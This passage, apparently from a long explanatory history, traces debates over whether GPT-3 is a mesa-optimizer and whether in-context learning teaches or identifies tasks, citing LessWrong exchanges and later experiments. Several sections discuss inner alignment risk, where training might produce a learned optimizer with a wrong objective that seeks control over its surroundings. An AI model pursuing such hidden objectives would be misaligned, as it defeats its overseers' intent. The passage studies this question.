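Shah doubted that the spectrum contained any sharp change. Human reasoning could also count as "a very good conditional model", so the difference between locating and learning might be more like that between warm and hot water than that between water and ice. Demski largely agreed. On this view, the safety argument is a matter of degree, so a single label for GPT-3 would not settle it.

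Demski had originally described Scholl's post as significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common. After Shah's criticism, he admitted that he hadn't read the paper closely enough to see what the experiments were, and edited the post to say that they provided only a small amount of evidence. He remained more concerned about inner alignment than before. He had previously thought of the problem as a black swan, a rare and unforeseeable event, but now saw no reason why larger systems would not keep moving towards learning on the fly. The bandit study prompted this extrapolation about future systems but did little to support it. In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argued that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" does not require explicit search.

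### Hubinger's argument about language modeling

Hubinger rejected the bandit study as evidence, but he wrote in reply to Demski that he had long thought language modeling had everything needed to produce mesa-optimizers.

Part of his argument concerned when learning has to occur. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm can change the network only after the network has acted and received a reward, so the network itself must work out anything it needs before acting. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the 2019 work that makes the argument about diverse environments, includes a similar point. The base optimizer can correct a network only after it has acted, whereas a network that searches can find a good action immediately, even in a new situation.

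One commenter was not convinced, because a training algorithm can update the network after every observation and so might do the learning itself between steps. If the timing of updates were the only obstacle to this, the network would have to do all of its own learning within a single time step. The commenter found this implausible because learning normally means a lasting change, and if a change lasts until the next step, the training algorithm has a chance to make the same change.

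Hubinger answered that he was using "learning" very broadly. He argued that if every efficient policy that does well must perform some operation, the network has to perform it too, because gradient descent cannot insert the result before the network acts. Asked for a task that requires learning within one step, he named language modeling. To predict what a person will write next, a model has to work out from the prompt what the person is trying to do, and then use that information.

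The commenter conceded that this was a good example and offered a harder one, a future GPT that is given new mathematical definitions in its prompt and has to produce original proofs. But this kind of learning need not involve search or an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. Hubinger's argument shows that a good language model must adapt during a forward pass, and GPT-3's scores had already shown that it did. The case for a mesa-optimizer still depends on the less certain claim that training would lead the model to adapt by search.

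### Memory without recurrence

The bandit network was recurrent, and Botvinick's group had listed memory among the conditions for an inner learner. GPT-3 passes no internal state from one token to the next, apart from what it can compute from the text. Demski suggested this might be a reason to treat the two cases differently, but doubted that it mattered. If GPT-3 could reconstruct what it had learned from the whole text at every step, its lack of recurrence should not be evidence against an inner learner.

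Branwen agreed. A recurrent network computes each internal state $h_t$ from the previous state and the latest input $x_t$:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The recurrent network's state therefore depends only on its starting state and the inputs so far, and usually preserves just part of the information in them. A large and deep enough transformer that receives all those inputs can compute the same thing through its stack of layers instead of over time. Branwen added that a GPT able to see only one token could not meta-learn, and neither could a recurrent network without an internal state.

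Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, replied that this holds only if computation is unlimited, and described a game to prove it. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits. Player B announces a string $y$ and then a string $z$. The rules include a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If $f(z)$ does not equal $y$, player A gets the full reward. If it does, player A's reward is the fraction of bits in the secret string that match $z$, which player B tries to minimize.

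Player B's best strategy is to choose $z$ at random, announce $f(z)$, and then reveal $z$. A recurrent network can keep $z$ in its internal state between the two announcements. A transformer has only the history, which contains $f(z)$ but not $z$, so it would have to invert the one-way function $f$ to reveal $z$.

Kosoy soon found a way around the problem. If the input includes random bits, the bits the transformer used to choose $z$ remain in the history, so the transformer can recalculate $z$. The same method lets a transformer imitate any recurrent network that uses randomness. Branwen kept asking where the recurrent network's randomness would come from, since such networks are normally deterministic, but by then Kosoy had conceded the main point.

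The exchange removed an objection in principle, though depth still limits what GPT-3 can imitate. A recurrent network that reads 2,048 tokens can perform 2,048 updates in sequence, each depending on the last. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it could not copy every such network step by step. But many kinds of learning don't need long sequences of dependent updates. For example, the estimate for a bandit arm depends only on the number of pulls and the number of rewards, regardless of their order. Attention is well suited to combining information from many positions at once.

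Another participant saw a practical difference in that a recurrent network controls what it stores in its state, whereas GPT-3 does not control the text it receives. This is true while GPT-3 processes someone else's prompt. But when it generates text, its output becomes part of the input for the next step, which gives it a kind of memory that it can write to, although anyone can read it.

### Maxwell's argument that prediction rewards look-ahead

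This left open whether search would help a network predict text. John Maxwell, a LessWrong contributor, argued in a September 19 post that it would. He started from beam search, which programs outside a language model sometimes use to generate text. The program keeps a few promising continuations, extends each by a word, uses the model to calculate the probability of each result, and discards all but the most probable. It can thus avoid a word that is probable at first but leads only to improbable continuations.

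Maxwell imagined a rhyming poem about cheese that has reached the words "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is "orange", but hardly anything rhymes with it, so a poet planning the next line would probably choose something else. A model that looked ahead would lower the probability of "orange" and predict the poem better. Training should therefore favor learning something like beam search internally. If GPT did learn this, it would be searching through possible continuations for those that score well, which comes close to the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer.

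Maxwell was unsure how often such situations arise. One reader thought they might be universal, and gave the choice between "a" and "an" as an example. The correct article depends on the word after it. Suppose the next noun will be "apple" with probability 0.7 and "pear" with probability 0.3. The best prediction gives "an" a probability of 0.7, and its average loss is 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that ignored the noun and always gave "an" a probability of 0.15 would have an average loss of 1.38. Training will favor the model that anticipates the noun, even though it predicts only one token at a time.

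David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, was immediately skeptical that search would add anything. GPT-3's training compares its prediction for each token with human text, and never has it continue its own output. Its ideal prediction is just the true probability of the next token given the text so far. By the rules of probability, this already includes everything that could follow:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t) = \sum_{s_{t+2}} P(s_{t+1}, s_{t+2} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t)$$

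In the apple example, the 0.7 for "an" is already the total probability of all futures in which the noun takes "an", so looking ahead cannot improve the prediction. Krueger did allow that a transformer might need some approximation to beam search to calculate this probability efficiently. Nostalgebraist made the same argument against looking ahead, and questioned why a network would develop a good predictor that ignores the future and then a search procedure on top to correct it. Internal beam search would take many weights to build and bring only a small benefit.

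Maxwell replied that nothing can improve a perfect predictor, but that GPT-3 was imperfect both during and after training, so the important question was which internal structures training would reward. This is a good answer to the claim that look-ahead is useless, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent would build a separate search procedure when it could improve the prediction directly.

The equation also weakens the link between look-ahead and mesa-optimization. To predict the next token, a model needs to add up the probabilities of all the continuations that contain it, whereas beam search looks for the single most probable continuation. A model that added up the probabilities of many continuations would be looking ahead, but it would not be selecting the one that scores best on an objective.

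Nostalgebraist's other objection was that text is too unpredictable for long searches to be worthwhile. Even the best possible weather forecasts deteriorate quickly, and text is similar because writers try to tell readers things they couldn't have guessed. The model's input also doesn't identify the author or the intended readers, and even a perfect simulation of every possible author would not show which one wrote the text. A continuation that the model generated internally would therefore almost always diverge from the real one after a few steps. Nostalgebraist also didn't accept that "orange" was a bad guess. The poem might be meant to illustrate the difficulty of rhyming, and the next token in Maxwell's own post was an ellipsis, not a color.

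Maxwell answered that look-ahead only has to be good enough to improve the next prediction a little, and that a text sometimes gives clues about its author. A byline with Maxwell's name, for example, makes it much more likely that Maxwell wrote what follows. Maxwell also suggested that a network that had learned to look a few words ahead might need only a small change to look much further. Maxwell expected this of recurrent networks but not of transformers like GPT-3, and nostalgebraist agreed. A recurrent network can repeat the same procedure to look another step ahead, while each layer of GPT-3 has its own weights and runs once per forward pass.

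Experience with beam search outside the model also did little to support Maxwell's case. OpenAI had not offered beam search as an option for GPT-3, and Maxwell speculated that it might have made no difference because GPT-3 was already searching internally. Branwen pointed out that beam search had caused repetition and other problems in open-ended text from much simpler networks since at least 2015. It still worked for translation, where there is more of a right answer. Its failure with GPT-3 therefore needed no special explanation.

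The reader who had suggested "a" and "an" thought GPT-3 did look ahead in effect, but not by beam search. It could use concepts that span many tokens, such as the rhythm of a sentence, a familiar phrase, or the idea of a paragraph. A model partway through an idiom can recognize it and predict the next word from it, without having to generate and compare endings. For the cheese poem, a model might simply have learned that poets avoid words that are hard to rhyme.

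Maxwell called these learned heuristics and considered them much less worrying than search, because they would be harder for a network to reuse for planning in an unrelated domain. The reader asked whether GPT would be a mesa-optimizer if it weighed several possible directions for a story in parallel, worked out which were most likely, and chose its next word accordingly. Maxwell replied that mesa-optimization probably wasn't a yes-or-no matter and that attention might count in some trivial sense, but that the important question was whether the planning would carry over to unexpected domains. The reader expected that it would, because knowledge of practically everything helps to predict text, and a model that weighs the likely results of putting a sock in a blender is already reasoning about more than words.

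Krueger thought that internal look-ahead would be a serious concern only if it began to include things outside the intended software environment, such as the hardware or the people using it. He preferred to remove a system's incentive to control its surroundings, for example by training it on a fixed dataset, because preventing mesa-optimization completely seemed extremely hard. Maxwell thought even partial prevention was useful. He doubted that managing incentives would be enough, since training is partly random and might find a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective before one with the right objective.

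Another reader tested the "a" and "an" idea on GPT-3 and concluded that the model probably looks ahead. But a correct article shows only that GPT-3 had some information about the coming noun. It might have compared several nouns, or the earlier text might have made one obvious. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measurements inside the network, which researchers made only later.

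## Whether a prompt teaches a task or identifies one already known, 2021 onwards

Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 acquires a new input-output rule from its prompt or uses the prompt only to identify a task it learned in training. Later writers called the first possibility task learning and the second task recognition. Researchers could test whether the model learned from its prompt by changing the examples and checking whether its answers changed. Unlike testing whether GPT-3 looked ahead, this did not require measuring its internals.

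### Translation prompts without examples

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that few-shot examples mainly help GPT-3 locate a task it already knows. If so, a clearer prompt with no examples should work about as well. They tried two such prompts on French-to-English translation. One put "French:" before the source phrase and "English:" after it. The other gave the phrase and announced that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates it. These are the BLEU scores for the model they took to have 13 billion weights:

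| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the GPT-3 paper, rerun | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

Without any examples, both new prompts beat ten examples in the original format. Adding one example to the "French:" prompt made the translations worse, because GPT-3 treated the example as part of a continuing story. With a smaller model and no examples, the "French:" prompt scored 23.5 and the masterful translator prompt scored 26.5, compared with 25.1 for ten examples in the original format. The GPT-3 paper reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test within the limits of OpenAI's service.

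The GPT-3 paper had therefore understated what the model could do without examples, and part of the rise in its few-shot scores came from the examples compensating for an unclear prompt. But translation was a favorable case for this argument, because Brown and colleagues had already attributed the model's ability to translate to its training.

### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned task location into a mathematical model. They assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual content and layout of a short biography, which stays the same from one sentence to the next. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. When the same model receives a few-shot prompt, it can infer the concept that the examples share. Its prediction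 is then an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The first factor is the model's prediction given the concept. The second is the probability of that concept given the prompt, which changes as examples are added.

Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model knows only two concepts. Under the nationality concept, a name is followed by the correct nationality with probability 0.6. Under the occupation concept, a name is usually followed by an occupation, and the correct nationality follows with probability 0.1. Before any examples, the nationality concept has probability 0.2, so its odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each correct example multiplies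 those odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6.

| Examples | Odds of the nationality concept | Its probability | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 54 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The correct answer becomes about three times as likely, although the model has learned nothing about Curie or nationalities. Task recognition therefore predicts a rising few-shot curve.

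Real prompts contain unnatural joins, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" that no ordinary biography would make. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided that each example supplies enough evidence for the right concept to outweigh the confusion from these joins. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the prompt's concept was among those in training, so it does not show whether a model could learn a new task.

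To test the theory, they trained small networks on artificial text built from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and produces a token at each step. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples made no difference when the training text contained only one concept, and the networks failed when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

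One result complicates the GPT-3 paper's claim that larger models are better meta-learners. On one version of the data, transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out text equally well, but the 12-layer model was 81% accurate on prompts and the 16-layer model was 85% accurate. Larger networks can therefore make better use of examples even when there are only five concepts to choose from.

The speed of learning also doesn't show whether a prompt teaches a task or identifies a known one. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an analysis of a model that mixes $N$ components, in which the error after $\tau$ tokens of context is at most about $\log(N)/\tau$. By this formula, choosing among a million known tasks would take only twice as much text as choosing among a thousand. A model that already knows a very large number of tasks could therefore identify the right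 one after a few examples and appear to be learning it quickly.

### Random labels

If a prompt teaches a rule, examples with wrong labels should teach a wrong rule. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving each example in the prompt a label picked at random from the possible answers, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. They ran each model in two ways, either predicting the label from the text or choosing the label that made the text most probable, and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12.

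Random labels lowered scores by no more than about 5 points in nearly all cases, and by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes often had larger effects. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. When the models predicted labels directly, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the correct set. The examples were of little or no use without the paired layout of inputs and labels.

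Random labels affected MetaICL least, lowering its score by less than one point. Researchers had fine-tuned this model to use few-shot prompts. Training a model on many few-shot tasks is close to the meta-learning that produced the bandit-playing agents of 2016, yet here it seems to have taught the model to rely on the format and ignore the pairing of inputs with labels. Min and colleagues suspected that the format was easier to exploit.

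A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab used the Bayesian account to explain these results. The example texts, the set of labels and the layout provide evidence about the concept, so a model can identify it even when the pairings are wrong. If the prompt in the two-concept example gave Einstein and Gandhi the wrong nationalities, each wrong answer might have a probability of 0.01 under the nationality concept and 0.002 under the occupation concept. Each would still multiply the odds of the nationality concept by 5, and after both the probability of "Polish" would be 0.53, only slightly lower than the 0.55 after two correct examples.

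Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels in the examples, but that they did learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the format and the kind of text.

The averages hid large differences between tasks, however. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reported that on one hate speech dataset, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, scored about 80 percentage points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point increase in wrong labels, or roughly 31 points between all correct and all wrong. The tasks on which labels mattered least were mostly ones the model could hardly do. Wrong labels do little to lower accuracy when a model is already close to guessing, so including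 such tasks in an average makes labels look less important than they are.

### Rules absent from the training text

In 2021, before the random-label experiments, Frieda Rong tested GPT-3 on rules unlikely to appear on the web. In one task, the correct label was "animal" for a sport and "sport" for a vegetable. GPT-3 performed almost perfectly, according to the Stanford AI Lab, and it did rely on the pairing of inputs and labels.

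The post suggested that a Bayesian account could still cover this case if a concept can be made of parts. GPT-3 might have learned from its training text to sort words into categories and, separately, to swap one set of labels for another, so the prompt would only have to identify the combination. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that nothing new is being learned, because a model that can combine known parts into a new rule can "recognize" tasks that never appeared in its training text.

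Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models examples that contradicted what they already knew. They reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples should score below 50%. With 16 examples of each class, small models mostly kept giving their usual answers. The score of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it was usually following the reversed labels.

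The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell to about 50% and no further. They could stop applying the familiar meaning of the labels but could not adopt the reversed one. This matters for the arguments of 2020 because they were about GPT-3, while the clearest success on this test came from a later model.

Wei, Lu and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights performed at chance, while the version with 540 billion performed well above it.

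In their most abstract test, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and a hidden linear rule determined whether its label was "foo" or "bar". The largest version of Codex, OpenAI's family of code models, beat chance by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. A model could hardly identify this rule from the meaning of the words, so the result is good evidence of task learning, although the performance was modest.

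Further training can strengthen both a model's ability to learn a task from the prompt and its reliance on what it already knows. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, was better than PaLM at learning from meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones. Developers can also train models specifically to learn tasks from the prompt. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, so that the models had to work out the relation between inputs and labels.

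Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, tested numerical functions instead of labels. They described machines that turn an input $x$ into an output $y$, listed some pairs, and asked the model to complete the next one. Each function was a straight line with some noise, with a slope of about −2 and an intercept of about −100. The model's error fell as it received more pairs. It matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression, which starts with a prior belief about the slope and intercept and updates it with each data point, even though nobody had told the model that the functions were linear.

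The comparison was easier than it sounds because the standard method started out expecting an intercept within a few units of zero, very far from the true value of −100. The model that Coda-Forno and colleagues call GPT-3 was also text-davinci-002, the later model that followed reversed labels so well. A LessWrong post, *Who models the models that model models*, provides some evidence for the original GPT-3, finding that it often matched logistic regression and similar methods on small numerical problems.

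A second, more informative part of the experiment put several machines in a row in the prompt, and the model did better on the later ones. At first it predicted rising lines with positive values, but after two machines it predicted falling lines, and after three its intercept predictions had moved towards −100. It was adapting both to the current function and to the family of functions. In RL² terms, this is one inner loop nested inside another, all with fixed weights.

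Fitting a line could count as either task learning or task recognition. The model cannot have stored every possible line, but it may well have stored the idea of a line and inferred two numbers from the prompt. The 2001 networks raised the same difficulty, since one identified a Boolean function from a list while another worked out continuous values. When the known tasks form a continuous range, recognizing one of them is much the same as fitting a model to data.

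### Separating the two abilities

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning side by side. They defined task recognition as whatever a model can do with the example inputs and the example labels when it has no information about which label belongs to which input. They then ran 16 classification datasets under three conditions:

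- Correct labels, which allow both recognition and learning.
- Random labels from the usual set, which allow only recognition.
- Abstract labels, such as 0 and 1, in a prompt that does not describe the task. The labels match the inputs consistently, so the model has to learn the pairing.

Models tended to associate even the number 0 with "negative", so the researchers picked a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt. They tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, and the open model families LLaMA and OPT.

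With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models grew and the prompts got longer, and the smallest GPT-3 model already beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with the correct ones.

These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 examples and models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Pan and colleagues also found that correct labels made little difference under those conditions, and that task learning appeared mainly in larger models with more examples. The results also help explain why GPT-3 failed to follow reversed labels, since a model can learn a meaningless label for a class more easily than one that contradicts what it learned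 in pretraining.

Success with abstract labels can still depend heavily on prior knowledge. A model that labels positive reviews "1" has to learn what "1" stands for, but it may have learned in training to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The "Gigamuru" sentences in the GPT-3 paper had the same limitation. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, performance with abstract labels improved less as models grew. Pan and colleagues conceded that what they called task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model maps new patterns to concepts it already knows.

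Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, looked for that kind of combination in LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta. They first altered the answers in the prompt, much as Pan and colleagues had done. With enough examples, the version with 70 billion weights scored above 80% on average, which is hard to explain if it could only select tasks it had met before. When they instead kept the original answers and altered the texts of the questions, the model scored near or below chance, however many examples it received. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored about 50%, against 41% for guessing, so the examples contained at least some pattern that could be learned.

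Li and colleagues concluded that the model was combining tasks it had learned in training, rather than selecting from a fixed list or running a general learning algorithm. The evidence against a learning algorithm is weaker than the evidence against a fixed list. A learning algorithm inside a language model would probably work on the model's internal features, such as how favorable a review is, rather than on raw words. Altering the questions would destroy those features before the algorithm could use them, but altering the answers would not. The experiment therefore rules out a learner that works equally well on any symbols, but not one that depends on the model's existing knowledge of language.

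These experiments used models released between 2019 and 2023. In most of the experiments, task learning increased with model size, so the much stronger models of 2026 probably do more of it than GPT-3 did. But the Flan-PaLM results are a reason not to extrapolate from size alone.

### Induction heads and the copying rule

Experiments on labels don't show which part of the network does the learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a specific mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). A transformer layer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. The researchers had found pairs of heads in different layers that together complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, these heads make the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

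Suppose a story introduces a character called Ada Quill and later reaches the word "Ada" again, with each name being one token. The pair of heads works as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Quill" now holds a record that "Ada" came before it.
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Ada". It finds the position of "Quill".
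3. The later head copies "Quill" from there and raises its probability as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. The second step uses the result of the first, so these heads appear in two-layer transformers but not in one-layer ones. The rule also works on sequences of random tokens, which the network cannot have memorized. Olsson and colleagues used such sequences to detect the heads.

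They suggested that induction heads in larger models follow a looser version of the rule, in which the earlier token only has to resemble the current one. Such a head could explain some of the results with meaningless labels. If a new review resembles an earlier one labeled "foo", the head would raise the probability of "foo". This lookup of similar cases resembles the store of associations Branwen had in mind when describing attention as fast weights.

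Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Every model with more than one layer had a short period early in training when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning was mostly correlational, and the researchers rated its strength as medium.

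"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure is broader than the few-shot scores in the GPT-3 paper, because a model can improve on it by reusing a character's surname from earlier in the text, without learning a task.

Induction heads undermine the idea that a model can only recognize what it already knows, since the link between "Ada" and "Quill" may exist only in the prompt. But they are poor evidence for learned optimization, because the search that Olsson and colleagues describe finds a match for a query and does not improve anything step by step. They mention mesa-optimization only as a future possibility, noting that in-context learning would be an obvious way for hidden optimization to happen, whether or not it does today.

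### Bursty data

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that this ability emerges when the training data contains many rare items and is bursty, meaning that an item appears many times in one place and rarely elsewhere. It emerges more strongly when the same item can mean different things in different places. Ordinary language has all these properties. A surname may appear a hundred times in one novel and nowhere else in the training text, so a model benefits much more from using the earlier pages than from storing the name in its weights.

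A network can also store common items in its weights and learn rare ones from the prompt. Chan and colleagues found that both kinds of learning can coexist when a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads take longer to emerge when the training context is longer.

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, data of this kind produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks. This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, whose recurrent networks used prompts better than their transformers, with 96% accuracy against 85% for the largest transformer on one version of the data. The results may differ because the tasks made different demands on memory. A recurrent network can choose among five known concepts by keeping only a running estimate of each one's probability,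 but to learn many new associations it would have to fit them all into its internal state. A transformer can go back to the earlier tokens.

### The number of training tasks

Hubinger and Branwen had argued that sufficiently varied training would push a network from storing solutions towards learning a general procedure. Raventós and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on a small scale in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each prompt gave input-output pairs from one hidden linear function, and they varied how many different functions appeared in training.

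A network that has seen $M$ functions with weights $w_1$ to $w_M$ could treat them as a list and average them according to how well each one fits the prompt:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m w_m, \qquad \pi_m \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m^{T} x_i)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is Bayesian task recognition, and it makes the best possible predictions for functions from the training set, but it can fail badly on a new function. If training contained only lines through zero with slopes of 1 and 4, and the prompt comes from a line with a slope of 3, more examples will move the network's estimate of the slope toward 4. The estimate from ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while penalizing large weights, would approach 3.

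With few training functions, the transformers behaved like the average over those functions and failed on new ones. Above a threshold, in the low tens of thousands of functions in the main experiment, they behaved much more like ridge regression and could handle functions not seen in training. Training did not reward this change, since averaging over the training functions would still have predicted the training data slightly better, but the general method was apparently easier for the network to learn.

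*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The list fits the training data better but becomes more complex with every function added, while the general method stays the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues modeled a network as a weighted mixture of these two strategies and could closely predict its outputs throughout training without looking at its weights. A network may first learn the general method and later replace it with the list, and this reversal takes disproportionately longer as the number of functions grows.

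These experiments support the argument from diversity better than GPT-3's scores did, because the experimenters controlled the number of tasks and could tell the two strategies apart. They also help explain why Xie and colleagues' networks, which had only five concepts to learn, failed on new ones. But web text isn't divided into countable tasks, so these experiments can't show whether GPT-3 had passed such a threshold. It may have passed it for some kinds of task and not for others.

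### Bayesian inference and learned optimization

In many cases, the Bayesian account is compatible with the idea that a model runs an optimization algorithm on its prompt, although people often present the two as rivals. Bayesian inference specifies what a model should predict, given its prior beliefs and the examples, and an optimization algorithm is one way to calculate that prediction.

Take a model with one weight $w$ that predicts $y$ as $w$ times $x$, and a prompt with the single example $x = 2$, $y = 6$. If the prior for $w$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, then the most probable value of $w$ is the one that minimizes:

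$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 2w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

The answer is 12/5, or 2.4, the same as ridge regression gives. Gradient descent can also reach it. If $w$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, its next values are 1.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.25, which approach 2.4. Optimization can therefore produce the Bayesian prediction.

In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) compare methods that explicitly adjust a model's parameters to the context with networks that adapt implicitly as they process it. They prove that both are equivalent to a form of ridge regression when the loss is squared error, the final prediction is linear and the features are fixed. Language models like GPT-3 do not meet those conditions exactly, so the proof shows that the two kinds of adaptation can be equivalent but does not establish that they are in GPT-3.

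The Bayesian account can still be wrong about a particular model. A Bayesian's expected next estimate must equal its current one, a requirement called the martingale property. For example, suppose a bandit arm has paid three times out of four and its estimated payout rate is 0.67. After the next pull, the estimate will be 0.71 if the arm pays and 0.57 if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average of these is still 0.67. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models, cites evidence that language models violate this property on data whose order should not matter. If so, they are at best approximately Bayesian.

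Researchers also disagree about the prior. Raventós and colleagues called their networks' behavior "non-Bayesian" because it departed from the best predictions under a prior limited to the training functions. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior that covers every possible linear function, so Wurgaft and colleagues treat both strategies as Bayesian. Task recognition and task learning differ here in how much the prior covers, and a network could do either with or without an optimization algorithm.

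Correct predictions alone are not enough to determine which method a network used. A network that answers 2.4 might have divided 12 by 5 directly, or it might have reached 2.4 through successive estimates of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1. Evidence for learned optimization has to come from those intermediate estimates, or from the errors a network makes when it has too few layers to complete the steps.

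## Small transformers that learn by gradient descent, 2022

Intermediate estimates are easier to look for in a small network trained on a problem with a known best solution. In 2022 three groups of researchers trained transformers on regression problems instead of text. Each prompt listed several inputs $x$, each with its output $y$ from the same random function, and ended with a new $x$ whose $y$ the network had to predict.

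The function changes from prompt to prompt, as it did between episodes in Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell's 2001 experiments. The 2022 groups mostly used linear functions, in which $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$. Statisticians have many algorithms for estimating these weights, which make different errors when examples or computing steps are scarce. Researchers could therefore compare a network's errors with those of each algorithm.

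### Learning linear functions from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 32 million functions and no text. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 18,000 times as many. Each function took 20 numbers as input and had 20 weights drawn from a normal distribution.

Their main benchmark was least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If several choices fit equally well, it takes the one with the smallest weights. No method does better on this problem on average. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, which is just enough data for least squares to find all 20 weights exactly. After 40 examples the error was 0.0006. Error was far higher for two cruder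 methods, one that averaged the outputs of the nearest examples and one that estimated the weights as the average of $y_i x_i$.

Garg and colleagues also checked whether the network had memorized functions from training. Using the closest match among all 32 million training functions would still leave an error of about 0.2. They then trained a network on only 10,000 functions, where the closest match would leave an error of about 0.5, and it did about as well as the original. This rules out the explanation that the network picks from a list of stored functions.

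The method also worked for more complex functions. A transformer trained on functions with only three nonzero weights out of 20 did better than least squares and about as well as Lasso, which is designed for such functions. Other transformers learned small neural networks and decision trees from the examples in a prompt. The transformer for neural networks was as accurate as a small network of the same design that the researchers trained on those examples by gradient descent.

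### Comparing networks with standard algorithms

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues asked which procedure such a network uses. Each input had eight numbers, and each prompt had 40 pairs. Their best network had 16 layers. They compared its predictions with those of least squares, ridge regression, nearest neighbors, a single gradient step on all the examples, and one pass of gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time.

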